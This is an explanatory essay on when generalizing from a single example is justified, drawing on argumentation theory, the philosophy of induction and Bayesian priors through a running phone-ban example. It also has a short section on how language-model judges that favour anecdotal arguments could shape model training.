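# Generalizing from a single example in AI reasoning and persuasion: when it is justified and whether judges notice when it is not

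## What an example can do in an argument

An argument from example infers a general claim from one or a few described cases. People argue this way in conversation, journalism, politics and science, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, someone might argue that phone bans raise exam results because one school banned phones and its results rose. This phone-ban argument gives no reason to think that other schools would see the same effect.

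Results at a real school can be harder to summarize than those at the invented one. In Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025), a former principal in Dothan named Longshore says state test scores did not change significantly after his school made students leave their phones in a lockbox all day. But he referred 20 students to summer school after the ban, down from roughly 80 the year before. Someone could truthfully present the school as a success by citing the referrals, or as a failure by citing the test scores. So the claim that "its results rose" already depends on which results are counted, before anyone generalizes from it.

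### Four uses of an example

How much an example proves depends on what the arguer is using it for. In *For Example*, the political scientist John Dryzek (2025) lists six functions of examples, several of which concern the reader's comprehension or the author's own thinking. To judge whether an example supports a conclusion, we need to distinguish only four uses. An example can be evidence for a general claim, an illustration of a claim that has other support, proof that something exists or is possible, or a counterexample.

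In the phone-ban argument, the school is the only evidence for the conclusion. The philosopher Trudy Govier argues in *Pursuing Reason* that the specificity that makes an anecdote appealing also makes it "scant evidence for generalizations". One bad meal at a restaurant, she points out, does not represent most of the service there, much less the service at restaurants in general. Her criticism fits restaurants and schools, which vary a good deal, but one case may be enough when the members of a kind hardly differ in the property at issue.

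ICAR's *Example*, an entry in the linguist Christian Plantin's dictionary of argumentation, quotes the rhetoricians Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who use "example" for a case that establishes a rule and "illustration" for one that strengthens adherence to "a known and accepted rule". Govier describes a news story that gives the inflation rate as 8.1% and then illustrates it with a man who cannot afford the vegetables his family needs. The figure comes from price statistics and does not depend on him. An illustration can still mislead. If the man were a single father of eight, several of them on special diets, he would struggle at almost any rate of inflation, and readers would get a false picture of what 8.1% does to a household.

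Govier admits that it is hard to tell whether an example is evidence or illustration. The distinction depends on whether the general claim already has support from elsewhere. A writer who states that phone bans raise results and then describes only one school doesn't make this clear. The school might illustrate solid research, or it might be the only evidence. Graders who mark down every anecdote will penalize good explanatory writing, but if they accept every anecdote, they will accept the phone-ban argument even when one school is its only support.

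A single case is enough to prove that something exists or is possible. One black swan proves that there are black swans. The ICAR entry gives the general rule that "some B are P" follows from "this B is P". The school in the phone-ban argument proves that results can rise after a ban, but not that they will do so again. Govier makes the same point about a small action group that succeeded in establishing a multi-million-dollar facility. Their success shows that such a thing can happen, but the next group would need a further argument that its own situation is relevantly similar.

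A single counterexample is just as decisive against a claim about all cases. Two is prime and even, so not every prime is odd. If one school banned phones and its results fell, then it is false that results rise at every school that bans phones. Govier notes that this inference is deductively valid, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if the premise is true. A defender of the general claim can dispute the facts of the case, or reply that the claim never covered every case. The ICAR entry describes a version of the second reply, in which the defender keeps the rule but concedes that it has exceptions. That may be reasonable, but the remaining claim is weaker than the one the counterexample refuted.

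### What kind of general claim

Much therefore depends on how much the conclusion covers. Proving something about "some schools" is very different from proving it about "every school", and people blur the two in ordinary speech. The table shows how a single school can support or count against each kind of conclusion, setting aside for now whether the ban caused the change.

| Conclusion | Phone-ban version | One school where results rose | One school where results fell |
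|---|---|---|---|
| All | Results rise at every school that bans phones | Fits the claim but does not prove it | Refutes it |
| Most | Results rise at most schools that ban phones | Slight support | Slight evidence against |
| A stated share | Results rise at 60% of schools that ban phones | Says almost nothing about the figure | Says almost nothing about the figure |
| Generic | Phone bans raise results | Slight support for an unclear claim | The speaker can call it an exception |
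| Some | Results rise at some schools that ban phones | Proves that there is at least one | Leaves the claim standing |

The phone-ban argument uses the form in the generic row, a general claim with no stated quantity. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* show that a generic isn't just another way of saying "all", "most" or "some". Speakers accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed", although more than nine in ten are. Similarly, "books are paperbacks" is false even though "books are usually paperbacks" is true.

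This looseness makes a weak argument easier to defend. Someone who says that phone bans raise results, and then hears of a school where results fell after one, can answer that she never meant every school. But her listeners may already expect a ban to work at their own schools. A fair critic has to ask her whether she means all schools, most or some, and then judge the example against that claim.

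A claim that a stated share of a population holds some view has a clear standard of evidence, which is a large enough random sample. *Generalizing*, a textbook chapter on critical thinking by Hample and Dai, compares three ways of reaching a conclusion about public opinion on taxes. A person could ask his best friend, who wants taxes lowered, and conclude that the public does too. He could interview a hundred people in a shopping mall and conclude that 62% of all citizens want lower taxes. Or he could commission a survey of a large random sample and report 55%, plus or minus 4. A random sample gives every member of the population an equal chance of selection, and only 384 people are needed to estimate a share to within five percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, whether the population is one million or 300 million. The hundred shoppers are much weaker evidence than a random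 sample of the same size, because people in one mall on a Thursday night don't represent all citizens.

Hample and Dai's remedy is to weaken the conclusion to match its support, with wording such as "maybe true" or "occasionally true". The phone-ban arguer could keep the story and conclude only that "a ban may help at some schools like this one", since the story could not prove more than that.

### Hasty generalization and its neighbours

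A hasty generalization is a general conclusion drawn from cases too few or too unrepresentative to support it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, it entered the tradition in 1662, when Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole's *Port-Royal Logic* added faulty induction to the errors inherited from Aristotle. Logic textbooks also call it converse accident. Lander University's *Converse Accident*, a teaching page, says the fallacy can also involve examples of a different kind from the one in the conclusion, as when someone generalizes about secondary schools from a primary school.

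The words "too few" in the definition leave room for cases where one example is enough. Lim (2024), in *Evaluation of an LLM in Identifying Logical Fallacies*, used a simpler definition: a conclusion about all or many instances on the basis of one or a few. Taken literally, that would make it a fallacy to finish one copy of a novel and conclude that the other copies end the same way. Whether a conclusion is hasty depends on how well the cases support it, which can't be settled by counting them alone. It also doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true. If careful research showed that phone bans raise results everywhere, the phone-ban argument would still be just as weak. Argumentation theorists therefore ask standard critical questions about an argument from example, such as whether the case is typical.

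Three other kinds of reasoning resemble hasty generalization but go wrong in different ways. One is argument by analogy, which moves from one case to another and need not involve a general claim. A head teacher might reason that a neighbouring school resembles hers, that its results rose after it banned phones, and that hers would probably rise too. She has made no claim about schools in general. The strength of her argument depends on how closely the schools resemble each other, and if they have similar pupils and similar problems with phones, it may be a better argument than one that generalizes from the neighbouring school to all schools.

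Inferring a cause from one sequence of events is a separate mistake, which logicians call *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). It doesn't require generalizing, since "our results rose because we banned phones" is a claim about only one school. Chalkbeat reports that test scores at Longshore's school were growing slowly but steadily before its phone ban and continued to do so afterwards. Someone who compared only the year before the ban with the year after could have seen a rise and credited the ban.

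The phone-ban argument combines the two errors. It first assumes that the ban caused the rise at one school and then extends the effect to bans in general. In *Anecdotes and Arguments*, Govier criticizes a similar argument about a woman with painful knees who takes a herbal compound for ten days and feels entirely better. Her recovery does not show that the compound cured her, and even if the compound did cure her, it might not work for other people, whose bodies and circumstances differ. An objector should know which step they are challenging, because each needs different evidence. A comparison with similar schools that had no ban would help support the causal step, and results from a larger and more varied set of schools would help support the general one. Graders mix up the two errors, which is unsurprising because one text can contain both. Lim tested GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since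 superseded, on short texts with known fallacies. Among the faulty causal arguments in which GPT-4 found a fallacy, it labelled 11% as hasty generalizations.

Cherry-picking is a fault in how an arguer selects cases. The arguer knows of many but presents only those that support the conclusion. Even an argument that cites twenty schools can mislead in this way, because the reader never hears of the others. A hasty generalizer, by contrast, may be honest and know of only one school. Govier imagines a man who markets an apricot gel to cyclists and collects reports that it made them faster. The reports count for less if the cyclists are all his friends than if they are just customers.

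Research on phone bans gives some idea of how easy it would be to pick a school that supports either side. A study of American schools found an average effect on test scores "consistently close to zero", according to the Washington Post's *School cellphone bans don't affect test scores or attendance, study finds* (2026). The Stanford Graduate School of Education adds that, over the three years after schools began locking phones in pouches, mathematics scores rose slightly in high schools and overall scores fell slightly in middle schools. A separate study in Florida found a gain of less than one percentile point in the second year. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes the international evidence as mixed. Even when the average effect is near zero, results at individual schools can change considerably, because they rise and fall every year for many reasons. With a long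 enough list of schools, an advocate of phone bans could probably find one where results improved, and an opponent could find one where they fell.

### Models as writers and as judges

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Models now write a lot of the explanatory and persuasive prose that people read, and they can write the phone-ban argument as fluently as any columnist.

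A model judge is a language model used to grade, compare or check texts, often ones written by other models. The user supplies a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and the judge returns a score, a preference or a list of faults. Developers use model judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and no team could read everything a model writes during training.

In an AI debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question and a judge, human or model, picks the winner. Researchers hope that debate will help with questions the judge could not settle alone, since each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If one debater cites the school whose results rose, the other can cite the national average. That helps only if the judge gives the average more weight than the single school. Experimenters have begun to test how well judges do in such debates.

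A judge's mistake about a single essay does little damage, but such mistakes do more when developers train a model on the verdicts. In one common arrangement, a model writes several answers to the same question, a judge ranks them, and training makes answers like the winners more likely. Suppose two answers draw on the same research about phone bans. One opens with a single successful school and concludes that bans work, while the other reports a small or absent average effect and draws a tentative conclusion. If the judge prefers the first answer even slightly more often than not, training over many thousands of such comparisons will make the model generalize from single cases more often, though nobody intended that.

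Developers and users also rely on judges to check a finished model's reports before anyone acts on them. If the checking judge has the same blind spot as the judge used in training, the weak generalizations that training encouraged are the most likely to get through. Too much suspicion is also harmful, because a judge that treats every use of a single example as a fallacy would train models to leave out illustrations that make statistics understandable, and would mark down valid counterexamples for resting on one case.

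## The argument from example and its critical questions

The critical questions for an argument from example come from the study of argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday argument whose premises give provisional support to a conclusion. Most schemes come with a set of questions that anyone making that kind of argument must be able to answer. In *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), the standard collection, Walton, Reed and Macagno credit this method to Arthur Hastings's 1963 doctoral thesis.

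Part of the motive was dissatisfaction with the old lists of fallacies. Logic textbooks long treated arguments from expert opinion as fallacious appeals to authority, although courts rely heavily on ballistics and DNA experts. Walton and colleagues think it more useful to ask whether each such argument is strong, weak or fallacious, and they include the argument from example among the patterns they would assess this way. The argument from example is very common. Walton and Macagno (2015), in *A classification system for argumentation schemes*, describe a study by Feng and Hirst of a database of about 660 arguments from newspapers, court cases and similar sources, in which it was one of five schemes that together made up 61% of the labelled instances. Feng and Hirst used phrases such as "for example" and "for instance" to detect it, but writers also use these phrases to introduce illustrations,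 so the wording alone can't settle whether an example is meant as evidence.

### The scheme

Aberdein (2019), in *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations*, reproduces the scheme from the 2008 collection. The premise is that in one particular case an individual, *a*, has property F and also property G. The conclusion is that, generally, if something has F, then it has G too. In the phone-ban argument, *a* is the school, F is having banned phones and G is having better exam results afterwards. The critical questions, in simplified wording, are these:

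1. Is the premise true?
2. Does the example support the generalization?
3. Is the example typical of the cases that the generalization covers?
4. How strong is the generalization?
5. Do special circumstances make it harder to generalize from the example?

The scheme covers only the general step of the phone-ban argument, the conclusion that results generally rise at schools that ban phones. Walton and Gordon, in *Jumping to a Conclusion*, give a separate scheme for the causal step, from a correlation between A and B to the claim that A causes B. Its questions are whether the correlation is real, whether it is more than a coincidence, and whether a third factor causes both A and B. A new head teacher who banned phones and also introduced extra revision classes could be that third factor.

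Govier is stricter. She counts causal claims as general claims and concludes that an anecdote about one case cannot support them. That seems right for "phone bans raise results", but a claim about what caused results to rise at one school is not general.

### Putting the questions to the phone-ban argument

The premise is that the school banned phones and its results rose. It is false if teachers never enforced the ban, or if the reported rise came from leaving out pupils who did badly. Published results and evidence that pupils handed in their phones would support only the premise, because however good that evidence is, it covers one school.

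The question of support is harder to interpret. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, takes it to be about whether the conclusion follows from the premise, but all the questions together are supposed to help us decide that. It is more useful if read more narrowly, as a check that the properties in the example match those in the conclusion. The phone-ban argument fails this check if the school took phones away only during lessons and the conclusion is about all-day bans, or if attendance improved rather than exam results.

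Govier's *Pursuing Reason* contains a political example of such a mismatch. A journalist asked George W. Bush whether the Iraq war had been worth the American lives lost. Bush answered by describing a meeting with a soldier's widow who, he said, had understood that the sacrifice was necessary. The rhetoricians Michael Leff and Christopher Oldenburg defend the story as an argument that drew on Bush's character, since it presented him as a compassionate leader. Govier replies that one meeting is too little to establish anyone's character, and that one widow cannot represent all bereaved families. She adds that neither his character nor the widow's attitude bears on whether the war was worth the lives lost. A larger sample of widows who agreed would still be irrelevant to that question.

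Whether a case is typical depends on the property in question. In an example from ICAR, looking at any bird will tell you how many wings birds have, but weighing one pigeon at 322 grams won't tell you the average weight of pigeons. Birds vary much more in weight than in number of wings, and nobody can learn that from one pigeon. A school, likewise, may be average in size and intake and still be a poor guide to the effect of phone bans. If its pupils had spent far more of their lessons on their phones than pupils elsewhere, they had more to gain from a ban, and the generalization would fail. A survey showing that phone use had been similar at other schools would support the argument, though it would not rule out every other relevant difference.

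Lumer lists "How strong is the generalization?" among the critical questions whose function is unclear to him. The most natural reading is that it concerns how much the conclusion claims. On that reading, the phone-ban argument would fail if it concluded something about "every school" but hold if it concluded something only about "some schools". Aberdein points out that an argument from example in mathematics can be rigorous only if the arguer can justify replacing "generally" with "necessarily", a standard that no argument about schools is likely to meet.

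The ICAR entry gives an example of special circumstances. From 1911 the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule published a detailed study of a Neanderthal skeleton found at La Chapelle-aux-Saints. He described a brutish creature that had a curved spine and could not walk upright, and his account shaped the popular picture of Neanderthals for more than thirty years. In the 1950s other researchers showed that arthritis had deformed the skeleton. The man had also had a damaged hip, a crushed toe and a broken rib. The skeleton was a good specimen for many purposes, but not for inferring how Neanderthals stood and walked.

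Special circumstances at the school could weaken the phone-ban argument in two ways. If an unusually able year group took the exams after the ban, the ban may have had no effect even there. If the school had a one-off grant to pay staff to collect and return the phones, the ban may well have worked, but schools without the money can't expect the same result. In the second case, the arguer could still limit the conclusion to schools that can afford to enforce a ban properly.

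### What "generally" means

The word "generally" makes the conclusion a rule with exceptions, so one counterexample does not refute it, although many would. The argument for the rule is also what Walton and colleagues call defeasible, meaning that we can accept its conclusion tentatively on present evidence but may have to retract it as new evidence comes in. In a deductively valid argument, by contrast, no new information can undo the step from premises to conclusion. Anyone who accepted Boule's description in 1911 and gave it up in the 1950s was treating it as defeasible.

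These two features are easy to confuse, and an arguer can exploit the confusion. A person who says "generally" admits that some schools are exceptions, but not that the rule itself might be wrong. If she dismisses every school where results fell as an exception, she lets no evidence count against the rule, even though she worded it as a defeasible claim.

People can also misapply a rule that has exceptions. *Hasty Generalization and Secundum Quid*, an entry in an online guide to fallacies, quotes Walton's remark that writers use the same set of names for two fallacies. One is a faulty inference from a sample to a wider population, and the other is overlooking the qualifications to a defeasible generalization. Walton and Gordon illustrate the second with the argument that fundamentalists are intolerant of other religions, Bob is a fundamentalist, and therefore Bob is intolerant. Even if the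 generalization usually holds, Bob may be an exception. Someone would make the same error by imposing a phone ban, on the grounds that bans generally work, at a school where many pupils are learning English and rely on their phones to translate.

The conclusion of the phone-ban argument is a generic statement, without the word "generally". There is evidence that people accept generic statements as true even when far fewer cases fit than they take such statements to imply. *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications* (Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, 2010) reports four experiments with statements about invented animals, such as "lorches have purple feathers". Participants given only the statement took it to mean that nearly all lorches have purple feathers. But participants also accepted such statements as true at a wide range of frequencies, even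 when only 10% or 30% of the animals had the feature. They more readily accepted statements about dangerous or distinctive features, which is consistent with how easily people agree that ticks carry Lyme disease.

If people treat claims about policies in the same way, a generic conclusion can grow stronger as people pass it on. A researcher who knows that results rose at a minority of schools might write "phone bans raise results", and a reader who knows nothing else about the subject may conclude that a ban would work almost anywhere. The figures are for claims about feathers, though, and may not apply to claims about exam results.

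### Who has to answer

Suppose a listener responds to the phone-ban argument by asking whether the school is typical. It then matters whether the arguer must show that it is or the listener must show that it is not. If asking the question is enough to defeat the argument, a critic can defeat any argument by asking questions. But if the critic must always bring evidence, an arguer can get away with any example the critic has not researched.

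*Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Godden and Walton, 2007) reviews two positions on the effect of asking a critical question. Walton held in 1996 that an appropriate critical question shifts the burden of proof, the obligation to support a claim, back to the arguer, and that her argument loses its force until she answers. Pinto objected that critical questions only show a critic where contrary evidence might lie, and that the critic must find it.

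Their solution is that a listener can ask the same question in two ways. He may ask "Is this school typical?" simply to find out more. He then has no burden of proof, and the arguer must answer, but she can do so briefly, for example by saying that it is an ordinary town school with average results. That restores her argument for the time being, and if the listener is dissatisfied, he must show what is wrong with the answer. But he may instead ask, "Didn't that school have a new head teacher the same year?" This question contains an accusation, which counts as an objection only if he has some evidence for it.

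A critic does not have to ask every critical question. Godden and Walton note that a participant may reasonably let a point pass because it matters little to the discussion or because a better objection is available, such as a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion. For example, a critic who knows of a large study that found no average effect would do better to cite it than to question the arguer about one school.

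These rules work well in a conversation where both people can look things up, but less well when only the arguer knows the relevant facts. The rules allow the arguer to answer, "It's a typical school, as far as I know," which puts the burden back on a listener who may be unable to check. Someone reading a newspaper column or a model's essay may have nobody to question, and so has to supply both the questions and the answers. A fair reader will not treat every unanswered question as defeating the argument, because no writer can anticipate them all, but a writer who bases a general claim on a single school should at least say why that school is a good guide to others.

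### Does passing the questions justify belief?

Lumer's objection to the whole approach implies that even if the arguer answers all five questions well, her listener may still have no adequate reason to believe the conclusion. For each scheme, he asks whether an argument that fits it and has true premises guarantees an acceptable conclusion, meaning one that is true, close to the truth or probably true. He counts 104 main schemes and subtypes in the 2008 collection and judges that 79 of them fail this test.

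Lumer thinks that eighteen of the failures are easy to repair. For instance, one scheme infers that a statement is true because a source in a position to know has asserted it. He would add the premise that such sources are right in the vast majority of cases, which would make the conclusion probable. But he places the argument from example among 57 schemes that have no easy repair, because too much is missing, what is missing is unclear, the conclusion is too strong, or the structure is wrong altogether. He also regards the question of support as an indirect admission of failure, because nobody would need to ask whether the premises support the conclusion if the scheme worked.

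A simple calculation shows why he has a point. Suppose that without a ban, results would rise at half of all schools in any given year. A listener thinks it equally likely that bans make no difference and that they increase this share to 70%. She then learns that results rose at one randomly chosen school with a ban. The probability that bans help rises from 50% to about 58% (0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5)). The premise is true and the school need not be unusual, but the example makes her only slightly more confident that bans help.

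Lumer also objects to Walton's view that an argument's success depends on how well the arguer handles questions about it. Lumer replies that an argument's quality can't depend on this, since people also assess arguments alone, including those of authors who died long ago. Questions may reveal that the school was unusual, but that was already true before anyone asked them.

Fifteen years before Lumer's article, Godden and Walton answered a related objection from Pinto. Pinto had argued that schemes cannot be standards of good reasoning, because some arguments that fit them give no support to their conclusions. Godden and Walton replied that the same reasoning would discredit deductive logic, since an argument in a valid form can have false premises and so fail to establish anything. This reply works less well against Lumer, because the phone-ban argument can have a true premise and still give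 very little reason to accept its conclusion, while a valid argument with true premises always has a true conclusion.

A better reply is to count the answers to the critical questions as part of the argument. Lumer himself does something similar when he repairs the eighteen schemes, partly by turning critical questions into premises. The phone-ban argument would then include the premises that the school is typical and that no special circumstances affected it. Govier rejects arguments from anecdotes to general claims, but she allows that one case would be enough if we knew it to be representative of all or most cases of its type.

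The strength of this reply depends on what "typical" means. If it means that the school responded to a ban as most schools do, the conclusion follows, but the arguer has assumed what she set out to prove. If it means that the school resembles most others in size, intake and previous results, she can check it without already knowing whether the conclusion is true. She then needs a further reason to think that schools alike in those respects respond alike to phone bans. That reason has to come from other schools or from an understanding of how phones affect learning, and it will usually support the conclusion more than the example does.

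In practice the two sides are closer than Lumer's count suggests. Godden and Walton say that the critical questions cover only the most common ways for an argument to go wrong, so an argument can be bad even if every question has an acceptable answer. Lumer considers well-chosen questions an important aid to critical thinking, but he denies that acceptable answers to them justify the conclusion. For the argument from example, he seems to be right. Acceptable answers to the five questions are a good reason to take the phone-ban argument seriously, and perhaps to try a ban for a year and compare the results with those of similar schools. They don't justify telling every school in the country that a ban will raise its results.

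### What the questions leave out

The most serious omission is a question about how the arguer chose the case. The question of typicality does not cover this, because a school can be typical in every respect that a critic would think to check and still have been chosen because its results rose. Suppose an advocate of phone bans looks through the records of forty ordinary schools with bans and writes about the one with the largest improvement. She can give honest, satisfactory answers to the questions about truth, typicality and special circumstances, because the school's results did rise, its pupils and teachers are much like those elsewhere, and nothing special happened there that year. Her readers still learn almost nothing about phone bans, because she cherry-picked the school.

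Walton and Gordon recognize the problem, but they classify overlooking or suppressing evidence as a separate error from arguing on insufficient evidence, so someone who checks an argument only against the five questions will not be reminded of it. The burden of proof also works badly, because usually only the arguer knows whether she looked at one school or forty, whereas a critic can investigate a school's intake or exam results. It would be sensible to make her say how many she looked at without waiting for an accusation.

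The critical questions also don't include one about other cases. The scheme for expert opinion, which Godden and Walton analyse in detail, includes the question of whether the claim is consistent with what other experts say. The counterpart here would be whether the example is consistent with what happened at other schools that banned phones. A critic could raise this under typicality, but it deserves its own question because it is often the easiest to answer, requiring no detailed knowledge of the school in the story, and the answer may make the rest of the discussion unnecessary. If results went up at twelve of the other thirty-nine schools and down at twenty-seven, it hardly matters whether the school in the story had a new head teacher.

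## When one case is enough

A chemist can report the melting point of bismuth after measuring a few pure samples, perhaps only one. Nobody should accept a general claim about exam results from so few cases, even if the arguer has good answers to all five critical questions. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is "in some cases, sufficient for a complete induction" (reasoning from observed cases to a general claim), while in others countless agreeing instances, with no known exception, do very little to establish a general rule. David Hume had noticed the problem almost a century earlier, when he wrote that eggs look as alike as anything does, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same.

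### How much the members of a kind differ

Whether one case is enough depends largely on how much the members of a kind vary in the property at issue. If either all samples of an element conduct electricity or none do, testing one sample settles the matter. Seeing one blue bird is much weaker evidence that its whole species is blue, because colour varies within some species. In *Variability and confirmation*, Thagard and Nisbett (1982) connected variability with the strength of generalizations. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) proposed it as a large part of the answer to Mill's question and tested whether ordinary people take it into account when they generalize.

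Forty-six psychology students at the University of Michigan, most of whom had never taken a statistics course, were asked to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. They read about a rare element called floridium, a bird called the shreeble and a tribe called the Barratos, then estimated what percentage of each had a particular property. Some students read about one case of each kind and others about three or twenty, and every case had the property.

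After reading that one sample of floridium burned with a green flame or conducted electricity, students most often estimated that 100% of floridium would do the same. They were just as ready to infer the whole tribe's skin colour from one brown-skinned man, but were much more cautious about body weight. Taken together, their estimates from twenty obese tribesmen or twenty shreebles were lower than those from one sample of floridium or one man's skin colour. Extra cases clearly raised the estimates for obesity, may have raised them for shreeble colour, and made little difference to the rest.

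After making their estimates, the students gave reasons for them. For conductivity, 31 of the 46 said in some way that all floridium was alike. For obesity, only five said this about the tribe, and they put the share of obese men at 79% on average, while the 31 who mentioned variation put it at 53%. Over all three sample sizes, the estimates average about 94% for conductivity and 58% for obesity. Some of the reasons may be rationalizations, since the students gave them afterward, but the reasons fit how much the estimates changed, if at all, with the number of cases.

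But beliefs about variability can be mistaken. In a second experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, 115 Michigan students watched videos of male students making small choices, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and estimated how 100 others had chosen. They generalized somewhat more from one man's choice when they believed he attended Ohio State than when they believed he attended Michigan. The difference was only marginally significant, but George Quattrone and Edward Jones had already found the same pattern at Princeton and Rutgers. People know how varied their own group is and tend to assume outsiders are more alike. Students also generalized more when they first listed the most common subjects, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university. If people think about schools in the same way, someone who knows only a few may be too quick to accept the phone-ban argument.

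The variability answer is also incomplete. To know that one case is enough, a person must already know how much the kind varies, and she can't learn that from one case. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, gives the example of a traveller who meets her first Italian. She hears him speak Italian and concludes that all Italians do, but when she learns that his name is Giuseppe, she doesn't conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. John Holland and colleagues, including Nisbett and Thagard, had advised reasoners in a book to take into account the kinds of things they were reasoning about. Russell objected that this advice assumed rules about kinds without explaining how anyone acquires them.

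Russell's own answer is that the traveller relies on broader regularities. Most people within a country tend to speak the same language, whereas almost every social group uses a variety of names. He requires that the broader regularity, if strictly true, would let her deduce the conclusion from the one case, and that it have support from outside the kind in question, such as what she knows about France and Japan. His clearest example is that Japanese drivers must all keep to the same side of the road, so we can learn which side from the first car we see there. We can know before going that there is a single side, because every other country we know of has settled on one.

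In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell call such a premise a determination rule, because it states that one thing (the country) determines another (the side of the road). Todd Davies later proposed a statistical counterpart called uniformity in *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988). For the phone-ban argument, the matching premise would be that the policy determines the effect on results, whatever the school. Few teachers would accept this about homework or class size, and it is hard to see why phones would be different.

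### Norton's local facts

The philosopher of science John Norton draws a more radical conclusion from similar examples, which he sums up as "all induction is local". In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares two inferences with the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. The first inference is safe, but the second is fragile because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He thinks no universal rule of induction could separate the two. The inference about bismuth is justified by a fact of chemistry, that samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, and there is no such fact about wax.

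Norton argues that a general rule permitting induction only within uniform kinds would not solve the problem, because nobody can say what "uniform" means in general without mentioning particular facts about bismuth, wax and everything else. Without those facts, "uniform" means only that induction works within that kind. If he is right, "low variability" is also an incomplete answer to Mill, because it doesn't specify which properties of which things hardly vary. Even elements are not always uniform. Norton notes that sulphur has forms with different melting points, so a chemist who generalizes from one sample needs to know which form she has.

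The philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds makes the same difficulty harder to avoid. Call something "grue" if it is green when someone observes it before tomorrow and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Yet we don't expect to find blue emeralds next week, and counting instances can't explain why. Russell and Norton both conclude that we reject the grue generalization because of other things we know about the world.

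Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, accepts what Norton says about bismuth and wax but denies that all induction can be local. On Norton's theory, a scientist who generalizes about bismuth must already know that elements are generally uniform. Somebody must have reached that generalization by an earlier induction, which relied on an earlier fact. If we trace these inductions back far enough, we reach a person who knows only what she has observed and what follows from it by deduction. Kelly argues that nothing she knows could justify her first induction. Norton had described this tracing back as a normal part of giving reasons in science, but that does not explain how the inductions began.

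Kelly seems to be right about the first induction, but readers of an argument about phone bans already know a good deal about schools. Using Norton's theory, they can usefully ask what fact about schools would support a generalization the way the uniformity of elements supports one about bismuth. Kelly's other point matters more in practice. He cites examples from astronomy and ecology, collected by Marc Lange, in which scientists with almost no relevant theory were still justified in generalizing from their observations. So it would be too strict to reject every generalization for which the arguer can't name a supporting fact. Without one, she can reasonably make only a much weaker claim, and we can calculate roughly how much weaker.

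### How much one success is worth

Let *p* be the share of all cases that have the property. Before seeing a case, a reader who doesn't know *p* can weight each possible value from 0 to 1 by how likely she thinks it is. These weights are her prior. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*,*b*), which weights each value in proportion to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1). When *a* and *b* are both large, most of the weight lies near the average, *a*/(*a*+*b*). When both are well below 1, most of it lies near 0 and 1, so the reader expects nearly all cases to have the property or nearly none.

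Now she observes one success. She multiplies the weight on each value of *p* by *p*, the probability of a success, which turns Beta(*a*,*b*) into Beta(*a*+1,*b*). The chance that the next case is also a success is the new average, (*a*+1)/(*a*+*b*+1). The table shows the results for three readers who all start by giving success a 50% chance but differ in how variable they think the kind is.

| Prior | What the reader expects | Chance that the next case is a success, after one success | Chance that more than 90% of cases are successes, after one success | Unbroken run of successes needed to make the next one at least 95% likely |
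|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = *b* = 0.05 | Cases are nearly all alike | About 95% | About 89% | 1 |
| *a* = *b* = 1 | Every share is equally likely | 67% | 19% | 18 |
| *a* = *b* = 10 | The share is somewhere near half | About 52% | Less than 0.001% | 180 |

The final column gives something close to a numerical answer to Mill. A reader who expects the cases to be alike learns as much about the next case from one success as a second reader learns from 18 and a third from 180. The three readers differ only in how much they expect cases of this kind to vary.

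The middle row looks open-minded, since someone with no idea how often phone bans work might give every share the same weight. After hearing of one success, she should think the next success twice as likely as a failure. But her probability that bans succeed at more than 90% of schools rises only from 10% to 19%. (After one success the weight on *p* is 2*p*, so the part above 0.9 is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.) One success can therefore justify a bet on the next school while the claim about nearly all schools remains probably false. This matters for generic statements such as "phone bans raise results", because people tend to hear them as claims about nearly all cases.

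A Beta prior can't justify a strictly universal claim, because it gives no probability to a share of exactly 100%. Mill's "complete induction" works only if the reader already takes seriously the possibility that every case is the same. Suppose she gives a 45% chance to "all", 45% to "none", and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the shares in between. One success rules out "none" and raises "all" to 90% (0.45 / 0.50). If she is certain that it is all or none, as with the side of the road people drive on in Japan, one success makes her certain of "all".

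The arithmetic doesn't show that the Beta calculation applies to schools. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), Norton defends probabilistic methods where background facts support their use, but denies that they are a default for every subject. The Beta calculation needs a definite population and a case drawn from it at random. Schools that ban phones early may have unusually determined heads, which would make them poor guides to schools where a government imposes a ban. The calculation also assumes we know that the ban worked in the observed case. If results would have risen at half of all schools anyway, a rise after a ban doesn't establish that the ban worked, and even the modest figures in the middle row are too high.

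### Learning how much a kind varies

Experience with other kinds of things can teach people whether to expect a new kind to be uniform. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) illustrates this with another of Goodman's examples. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws one black marble from a new bag. That marble alone would be weak evidence about the rest of the bag, but the earlier bags give her good reason to think that all the marbles in it are black. Her belief that each bag in the stack holds marbles of a single color is an overhypothesis, a general belief that guides her beliefs about particular bags.

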